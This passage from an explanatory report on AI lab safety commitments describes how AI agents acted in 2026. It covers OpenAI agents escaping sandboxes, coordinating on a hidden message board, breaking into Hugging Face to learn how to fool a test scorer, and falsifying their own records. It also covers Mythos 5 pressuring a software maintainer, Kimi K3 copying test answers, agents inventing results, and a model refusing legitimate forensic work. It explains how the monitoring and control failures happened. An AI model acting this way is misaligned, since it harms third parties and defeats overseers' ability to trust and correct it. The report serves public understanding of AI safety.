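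The argument that a lab raises the risk by stopping alone holds only if that lab is much more careful than the ones that overtake it. In Gan's model, where all the labs are equally careful, one lab's restraint lowers the risk somewhat. If a careful lab had two reckless rivals, its restraint might raise the risk instead, because its research and influence would have less effect. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much labs differ in how careful they are, and every lab has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals.

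OpenAI's pause is also a counter-example to the strongest form of the argument. The company stopped part of its work without waiting for anyone else, and it still had Astra on the market by October. A leading lab can evidently withstand a short pause, though perhaps not a long one.

Critics worry that each lab that loosens its safeguards gives the next an excuse to do the same. If Larkspur loosens its safeguards and cites Foxglove, a third lab can cite Larkspur, which has the better reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by labs worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

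OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than those of the rival it cites should keep labs from weakening their safeguards in turn, provided that each lab compares them accurately. But the labs grade their own safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good protection may be very different from another's. If every lab slightly overrates its own safeguards, each can end up with weaker protection than the lab it cites while sincerely believing that it is more careful.

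A conditional promise can also encourage caution. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful, since they would not fall behind Anthropic by taking longer. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, makes it official policy to copy unsafe rivals within limits, a behavior also seen in the race experiment.

Anthropic's version is weak because of where it puts the burden of proof. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming what a rival has done, and must keep them in place when it can't confirm this. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it is free to go ahead without that evidence, which it expects to lack in many cases. Because labs keep their most capable unreleased models secret, Anthropic's promise to delay may never take effect, even if its rivals are all behaving well. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that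 hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain applies here. OpenAI's wording handles missing evidence better, although its exception is too broad.

### What Chinese labs have signed

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behavior before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. These promises resemble American ones of the same period, but they set no level of model capability at which a company must add a safeguard or stop.

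Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop a model if they could not keep its risk below them. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework of this kind, none of them Chinese. Chinese labs therefore entered 2026 without a published equivalent of OpenAI's commitment to halt or Anthropic's former commitment to pause.

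Chinese labs' actions could release American labs from some of their safety commitments. If a Chinese lab released an open-weight model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI could probably invoke its exception, since published weights rule out safeguards such as user bans. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor near the threshold, so a single such lab that publishes no safety case can keep the promise from applying. The Chinese labs' lag makes this somewhat less likely, because a lab eight months behind may not count as near the threshold.

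### What safety costs

Labs have a financial reason, beyond the price of any one test, to want exceptions to their safety commitments. Trout argues that labs underfund safety research because they must pay for much of it up front while their rivals share the benefit. If Larkspur spends a year finding a better way to detect deception and publishes it, Foxglove can use the method the next day. Anthropic's promise to copy good safeguards would spread them to another lab, which is useful to the public but discouraging to the lab that invents them.

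In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, a fifth of the compute it had already secured on a new team that would work out how to control AI smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

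Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current framework commits a fixed amount of resources to safety work. Anthropic makes one executive responsible for ensuring that safety work has enough resources, and OpenAI leaves that decision to its chief executive or a delegate. Staffing is hard to judge from outside, partly because labs move safety work between teams. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in August 2026 and divided responsibility for cyber threats, biological risks and loss of control among other units. That could mean less safety work, or it could put the people who do it closer to those who train the models.

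Since August, OpenAI has run detectors on the internal activity of its stronger models during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and during tests that involve tools. It previously monitored only some of this activity. The detectors check every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

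OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference compute is the computing power used to run models rather than train them). Constantin overstates this as a fifth of the machine, because the percentage applies only to the monitored part. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also devoting more compute to understanding how its models reason and act, but gives no amount.

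Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs little compared with training it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post written before GPT-6 existed, bases its estimate on the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that do this testing, METR (about $5 million) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). Allowing for higher salaries, OpenAI might pay $25 million for the same work. That would add a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6 if training cost $25 billion, the low end of the post's range.

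People at the labs told the blogger that most of the burden comes from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs as a more complete estimate. He adds another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With both costs included, an American lab that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. He concludes that safety rules of this kind cost too little to decide the race with China.

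The estimate covers only the rules that American lawmakers were then debating, and a lab that takes loss of control seriously has to do more than those rules require. Suppose $5 billion of a $25 billion training run is spent on inference that needs monitoring. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring would cost $1 billion, forty times the cost of testing. OpenAI also had to rebuild the closed environments in which it trains and tests its models. It said this brought "great cost and delays", but it did not publish a figure.

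Delay is the hardest safety measure to express as a share of training costs, because its effect depends on how far behind the competitor is. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Two weeks is 6 to 12% of its lead over a Chinese lab that is four to eight months behind, but nearly half of the thirty days that separated Anthropic's Fable 5 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned training run was still on hold, with no restart date.

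## OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke out of tests

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 partly because its agents had attacked another company. In July, during a test of hacking ability, hundreds of them escaped their sandboxes and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorized attack by a group of AI agents. OpenAI also describes how it handled similar behavior in the weeks before anyone outside the company knew, so readers can compare its responses with and without an outside victim.

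### Ten weeks of warnings

The behavior started in ordinary training. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on an internal server, asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had intended these agents to work in isolation, but others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both in late May, but in early July the managers responsible for security incidents still did not know about the message board.

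On 26 June agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI's staff then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, closed the security holes they had found and restarted testing on 7 July.

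A day later the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Along the way they misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. They also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of research computers.

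Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had got into its network, but it did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face told them its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had learned of the attack about a week late. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

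The episode partly fits the definition of loss of control. OpenAI's first repair worked for about a day after testing restarted. Once staff understood what was happening, they cut the agents off within hours. OpenAI could have stopped the agents for most of the ten weeks, but the people able to do it did not know they needed to.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons before acting).

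OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to sell. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy.

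ExploitGym gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198.

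Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But some had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents would have passed with the flags they already had.

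In its own summary, OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood's explanation seems better supported, because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept going for days. It's also more worrying, because it means the agents were looking for a general way to deceive whatever judged their work, rather than stealing an answer to cheat on one task.

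In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also tried to falsify their own records by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were small trials and easy to spot. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a person investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assignment, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Other agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

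The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so they could not judge its conduct. They had to rely on AI models for much of the reading, though they describe the models as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mark. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly for fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. Their account of motives rests on many agents' own written reasoning and is probably right.

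### OpenAI's response

The table lists OpenAI's main steps in 2026 and rates them on the scale of response.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Level | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | Rebuilt the server that agents had taken over and resumed testing | 3. Changed practice | The server crashed |
| 20–25 July | Stopped the test, then shut down the experimental model | 3. Changed practice | An internal alarm and evidence from Hugging Face |
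| 21 July | Told the public that its agents were responsible | 2. Disclosure | Hugging Face had already announced the break-in |
| July–August | Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August | 4. Costly restraint | The break-in and Astra's test results |
| August | Isolated its test systems and widened its monitoring | 3. Changed practice | The break-in |
| 7 August–3 September | Slowed GPT-6 Astra and restricted its hacking abilities at launch | 4. Costly restraint | OpenAI's own tests |
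| 26 August | Published its technical report alongside the outside investigation | 2. Disclosure | The break-in |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | 4. Costly restraint | OpenAI's own tests |
| November | Announced stricter release rules and embedded outside assessors | 1. Statement, until the changes are visible in use | Unclear |

The contrast between OpenAI's responses on 5 July and 20 July is the best evidence that an outside victim changed its behavior. On 5 July staff knew that agents had seized control of an internal server, and they had the test running again two days later. On 20 July they learned that agents had done much the same to another company. OpenAI then blocked the test entirely, and by 25 July it had stopped all work with the experimental model. The company, the test and the main model were the same both times. Part of the difference comes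 from better information, since the managers in charge on 5 July did not know about the message board, but OpenAI also could no longer fix the problem privately once another company was involved.

OpenAI deserves less credit for its 21 July disclosure than the speed of it suggests. It published within a day of connecting itself to the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face already had a trail leading to an OpenAI server and would probably have named OpenAI anyway. The August report was more voluntary, because in it OpenAI admitted that it had ignored an alarm on 27 June and had missed signs in May, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found important gaps in what the company had told the public.

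### How much the pause cost

OpenAI's training pause counts as costly restraint, though the cost was modest. Experts told Fortune in August that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The cost of the delay itself is unknown. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

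OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and launched it on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. It went first to a limited set of organizations, with ordinary paying customers to follow within days. Its most advanced hacking abilities remained restricted to a small group of testers. The large training run that had no restart date on 18 August resumed ten days later, according to OpenAI, although the company was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

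Even so, the timing goes against a simple race model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the same day Hugging Face reported the break-in. In Armstrong's model a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks, but OpenAI took more. It also paused some work without waiting for Anthropic, its main American rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were close to going public, when news of delays is especially unwelcome. A single short pause can't refute the model, but it shows that a lab under strong competitive pressure can stop some of its work for a few weeks.

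### Whether the repairs work

Before the break-in, OpenAI had stronger safeguards for its customers than for outsiders its tests could harm. Its products had filters that blocked dangerous requests and a second model that reviewed risky actions, but to measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without either. It also had tools that checked models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but had not switched them on for this test. This fits Trout's argument that companies fix the failures customers see before those that affect other people.

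OpenAI has since isolated high-risk test systems more thoroughly and extended its monitoring to tests like ExploitGym. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced a test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. These changes in practice address much of what went wrong in July.

The evidence that these measures would prevent another incident comes from OpenAI itself. The company calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had already used lessons from the incident to train its monitors to spot this behavior, so the result probably overstates how well they work.

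OpenAI also built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks that gave models opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but OpenAI had been training its newer models against the kinds of misconduct it saw in July, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without becoming trustworthy in general.

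The next model gave some reason for this caution. Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI abandoned its successor.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

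This is the clearest case of costly restraint at either company. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, whereas the training pause affected work in progress. The company expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, the ability that customers for agents pay for.

The cancellation was manageable for OpenAI because it had plenty of other new products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation delayed an upgrade to its top model by perhaps a month or two. A trailing lab with one model and little money would have found the same decision much harder.

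The break-in was at most an indirect cause. OpenAI did not cite it as the reason, and the October date comes from press reports, not an earlier public promise. But on 18 August the company had said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. A model that deceives its testers might have passed under the old standard, particularly if OpenAI could have relied on filters to contain it. It seems likely that the events of July led OpenAI to tighten its standard and that GPT-6.1 Astra's own test results were the direct cause.

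OpenAI's November announcements are harder to rate. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It also agreed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company, on terms described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their value will depend on whether they can investigate problems that OpenAI did not choose for them, which the July investigators could not do.

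### The case that it was a containment mistake

Sceptics think people have read too much into the break-in. The consultancy Forrester treats it mainly as a containment failure, in which OpenAI gave models a goal that rewarded breaking into software, weakened their tendency to refuse, and then put them in a sandbox that failed to contain them. If that explanation is complete, OpenAI needs better containment for its tests, and the break-in is little reason to slow AI development.

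Much of the record supports this view. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and given some tasks that nobody could solve. One of the outside systems the agents used was hosted on Modal's service, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Modal executive explains that a customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software its customers get, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

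CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The best evidence for this is from May, when agents first misbehaved while filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, yet one tried to compromise an internal server and another used somebody else's Hugging Face credentials. Confusion about the rules also can't explain everything that happened in July, because some agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and then attacked it anyway.

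Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the experimental model and found that agents probed forbidden systems and sent each other unauthorized messages more often as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of this behavior because it helped agents complete tasks. Because the warnings in May were missed, later agents could go on learning from the same unintended access.

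The hundredfold reduction helps customers but doesn't fully solve the problem for labs, which have to run some tests with safeguards off to find out how dangerous a model would be if the safeguards failed. A lower rate of misconduct also gives less protection when agents share what they find. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a rare lapse is likely to happen somewhere, and other agents can then build on it. In July, hundreds did so after one agent posted Hugging Face credentials to the message board.

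Both sides are partly right. The agents tried to reach Hugging Face because they were poorly aligned, and poor containment let them succeed. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is another reason to take poor alignment seriously, because a better sandbox would not make a model honest with its users.

### Anthropic

Anthropic dealt with an escape three months before OpenAI did. In April 2026 it published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for Mythos Preview. A tester had told an early version of the model to try to leave its sandbox. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Mythos Preview and withheld it from the general public.

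Anthropic's restraint was costly, and no public scandal had forced it. Anthropic was chiefly worried about how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, and about what attackers would do with it, so the escape was probably not the main reason for the decision. The decision resembles OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities more than its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic also had an incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which the institute published in October, reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was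 a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the episode, which counts as disclosure. In the same month it gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. If METR fully uses this access, the arrangement amounts to a change of practice, and a stronger one than OpenAI's in July, because investigators already inside a company can notice a problem before its managers decide there is one.

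Neither step required Anthropic to delay a product. In August it had rejected the idea that it needed to slow down, although it too had seen agents leave their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder. Anthropic's only costly restraint in this period came before the summer's incidents, so it can't be evidence that they made the company more cautious.

### What moved the labs

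The labs made most of their sacrifices because of their own test results. OpenAI slowed Astra after finding that it might have Critical hacking abilities, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it deceived testers. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview because of its abilities. The main exception is OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI gave Astra's results as a second reason.

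Staff had some influence because they had to act on the test results. The on-call team's decision in June let the agents continue, and researchers' objections stopped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Several senior people with safety or ethics roles had also left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. They may have left because they were dissatisfied, but they could equally have had personal or commercial reasons, and no later change can be traced to their departures. Those who remained spoke with more alarm than before. In a briefing quoted by eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described an "incredible feeling of urgency". That is only a statement, but some of OpenAI's training was on hold when he made it.

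There is little sign that customers demanded restraint. The break-in did not touch their data or interrupt OpenAI's services. If anything, the changes made the product less convenient, another small drawback that OpenAI accepted. The company warned that Astra's new monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work.

Public opinion is harder to assess. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. A poll taken after July can't show on its own whether the break-in changed anyone's mind, and this one was published after OpenAI had paused training and cancelled a model. OpenAI's announcements in August and September didn't mention public opinion, although a company preparing to sell shares has reason to care about it.

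Legal pressure mostly came too late to explain the earlier steps. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Every costly step in the table was complete by then. CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began over the summer. The companies may have known about the investigation before October, so it could have encouraged them to document their safety work or invite outsiders in. Fear of being sued can also influence companies long before anyone files a claim.

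The federal restrictions on model releases date from June, before the break-in, so they were not a response to it. They may still have made OpenAI more careful in August by giving it a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. But the White House did not order the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the information about its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

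METR's campaign for outside scrutiny more plausibly influenced the autumn's changes. In late July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR asked AI companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Within four months it had staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. The July investigation had also shown both companies that outsiders could read sensitive transcripts and publish their findings without revealing a lab's research secrets.

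### Whether other American labs learned from it

Almost all the visible responses come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to explain their own incidents. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had reason to act, because, as The Decoder notes, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Any lab that lets agents share a server could also have the same problem as OpenAI.

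The lack of public action is only weak evidence that these three companies did nothing. An engineer at Google who read OpenAI's report could have closed the same gap in an afternoon without telling anyone. Such changes take little work and don't slow a company down, so even rivals have good reason to make them. A cancelled release is much harder to hide, and copying one would mean giving up sales because of another company's accident.

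OpenAI has tried to turn its experience into a common standard. In a later policy statement, it promised to work with other frontier labs on voluntary safety rules, with or without government support. It also promised to argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

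## Chinese developers after the OpenAI break-in and Kimi K3's escape

An international agreement to slow down would need Chinese labs to join. Chinese media first reported the break-in as an American failure that a Chinese model had helped clean up. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, after an American model refused to help.

### A runaway American model and a helpful Chinese one

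The state-run Global Times covered the story on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted an expert who thought the case exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, state-led accounts on the social network Weibo spread hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". ChinaTalk's writers doubt that Beijing necessarily ordered this, because patriotic stories sell well in China anyway.

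The story was also useful in a trade dispute. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and press reports suggested that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, an American technology official, had accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Chen and colleagues presented the case against a ban immediately after discussing Hugging Face's experience, and noted that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed one.

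By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems during tests. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) raises the suspicion that such disclosures are partly advertising. The state news agency could cite Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. But advertising is a poor explanation for OpenAI's disclosure, because Hugging Face already had a trail leading to an OpenAI server. Xinhua's article, dated 9 August, leaves out Kimi K3, whose escape had made headlines that week.

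Other Chinese coverage was more sober. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, reported on the break-in on 29 August, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings in English and Chinese. It asked how developers could detect such behavior in time and stop agents from increasing the danger by working together, but ChinaTalk found no mention of possible policies. The newspaper also interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who wants companies to treat every agent as a potential insider threat, limit its privileges, record everything it does and isolate it automatically when something goes wrong. OpenAI made changes of this kind to its test systems in August.

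Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, had drawn similar lessons in July. He worried more about the agents' persistence than their skill. A human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can keep going after 10,000 and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of working, an agent that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in.

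Zhou wants developers to set hard limits in advance on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and to cut it off as soon as it behaves abnormally. He also recommends using a separate security agent to monitor the working one, which is a product his company might sell. He has less to gain from his call for stricter disclosure of AI incidents, in which companies would separate what they have confirmed from what they are guessing.

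### What GLM-5.2 did

Wu (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 attack logs with a leading American commercial model. The logs contained real attack commands, and the model's guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the logs and credentials never left the company.

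Some writers credit GLM-5.2 with more than that. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, writes that Hugging Face used it to detect and respond to the breach. Wei (2026) goes further in the headline, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. The best support for that claim comes from Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, who told CNBC that the company had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and had been able to "contain it very quickly" with the model's help.

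The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read OpenAI's report and the outside investigation closely, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack. Hugging Face also described the work that the American guardrails had blocked as "forensic". GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have helped investigate the attack rather than fight it off. Its analysis may still have sped up the clean-up by showing which stolen credentials to cancel. If so, Jernite's remark would be accurate, but the headline would still be wrong.

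GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face could run it privately and it did not refuse the work. A capable open-weight model from any country might have done as well. Zhou similarly told Chinese companies that what matters is having models they can run and control themselves, and that the lesson was not simply that domestic models beat American ones. But the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so arguing for openness also promotes Chinese labs. Chen and colleagues cite Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41% of the past year's downloads.

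If customers choose a model partly because it doesn't refuse, adding guardrails could reduce the developer's sales, which gives Chinese labs a commercial reason to leave them out. But attackers can download the same model as defenders. American labs can serve defenders another way, by approving trusted security teams in advance and giving them a version with fewer filters. This would keep the guardrails in place for everyone else, but it would not help a company that first applies on the day it discovers an intruder.

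A guardrail against hacking requests also serves a different purpose from a sandbox. The guardrail limits what a model will do for its users, but a model that refuses to read attack logs might still cheat on a test if it finds a way out of its sandbox.

### How Kimi K3 reached GitHub

In early August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had left its sandbox during a test of its hacking ability. Reports differ on who ran the test. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places it in the United Kingdom. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) refers to a "British AI Security Institute testing sandbox", which could also suggest that the test took place there.

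Frontier Security ran the test. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), the firm worked independently, using free software from the institute, which was not involved. Confusion about who ran the test probably began with reports such as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, which correctly describes the institute as the developer of the testing environment but is easy to misread.

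The most detailed account of the escape is *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), from the newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). K3 probed its network connection and found it could not reach most websites. But the sandbox allowed access to a short list of sites that supply software packages, including GitHub, where programmers store and share code. K3 used a standard command to download the test's code from GitHub, then read the answers in the files.

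Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the firm had found a leak in the sandbox and that K3 had exploited it, which suggested that the model lacked the internal guardrails of its rivals. The institute called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users of its Inspect software must configure it for their own tests. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Both could be right about the facts, because default settings can be unsuitable for a particular test.

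Singer's conclusion about guardrails is harder to accept. Frontier's own researchers warned that other strong models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, which would mean the weakness is not specific to K3. To show that K3 was worse than American models, Frontier would need to put them in the same sandbox and count how many took the answers.

The case is much milder than OpenAI's. K3 used a connection that someone had left open, and Wang Tiezhen, who used to run Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific partnerships, told the Chinese newspaper that the model had shown no attacking behavior. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) notes that this may not make K3 safer, since the answers were publicly available. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get something private. The test doesn't show whether K3 would have tried the same if the answers had not been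 on GitHub.

Moonshot compares badly in one respect, because K3 was already public, whereas several of the American escapes involved unreleased models or versions with some safeguards switched off. Moonshot had released K3's weights on 27 July, about ten days before Frontier's announcement. It could therefore no longer withdraw the model, though it could train its next one to respect the limits of a test.

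### Signs in other Chinese models

K3's behavior was not unusual. *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista and Chen, 2026), examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, and some of the agents had non-Chinese developers.

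In a March 2026 experiment, agents bid for a customer's contract after receiving descriptions of their own product and the customer's needs. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and those running on Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. After the agents had learned from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. This increase must refer at least partly to a different measure, because a share of 84% or 88% cannot rise by 20 points. American models gave similar results. The setting is realistic, since Chinese government guidance from May lists bidding and tendering among the possible uses of agents.

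Another study gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents on both Chinese and American models guessed the answer, switched to another source, simulated results or invented files instead of admitting failure. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Reuters investigation, reports that the researchers do not regard this as ordinary hallucination, because the agents had enough information to know that they had failed. In ordinary hallucination, a model states something false without any sign that it has the facts.

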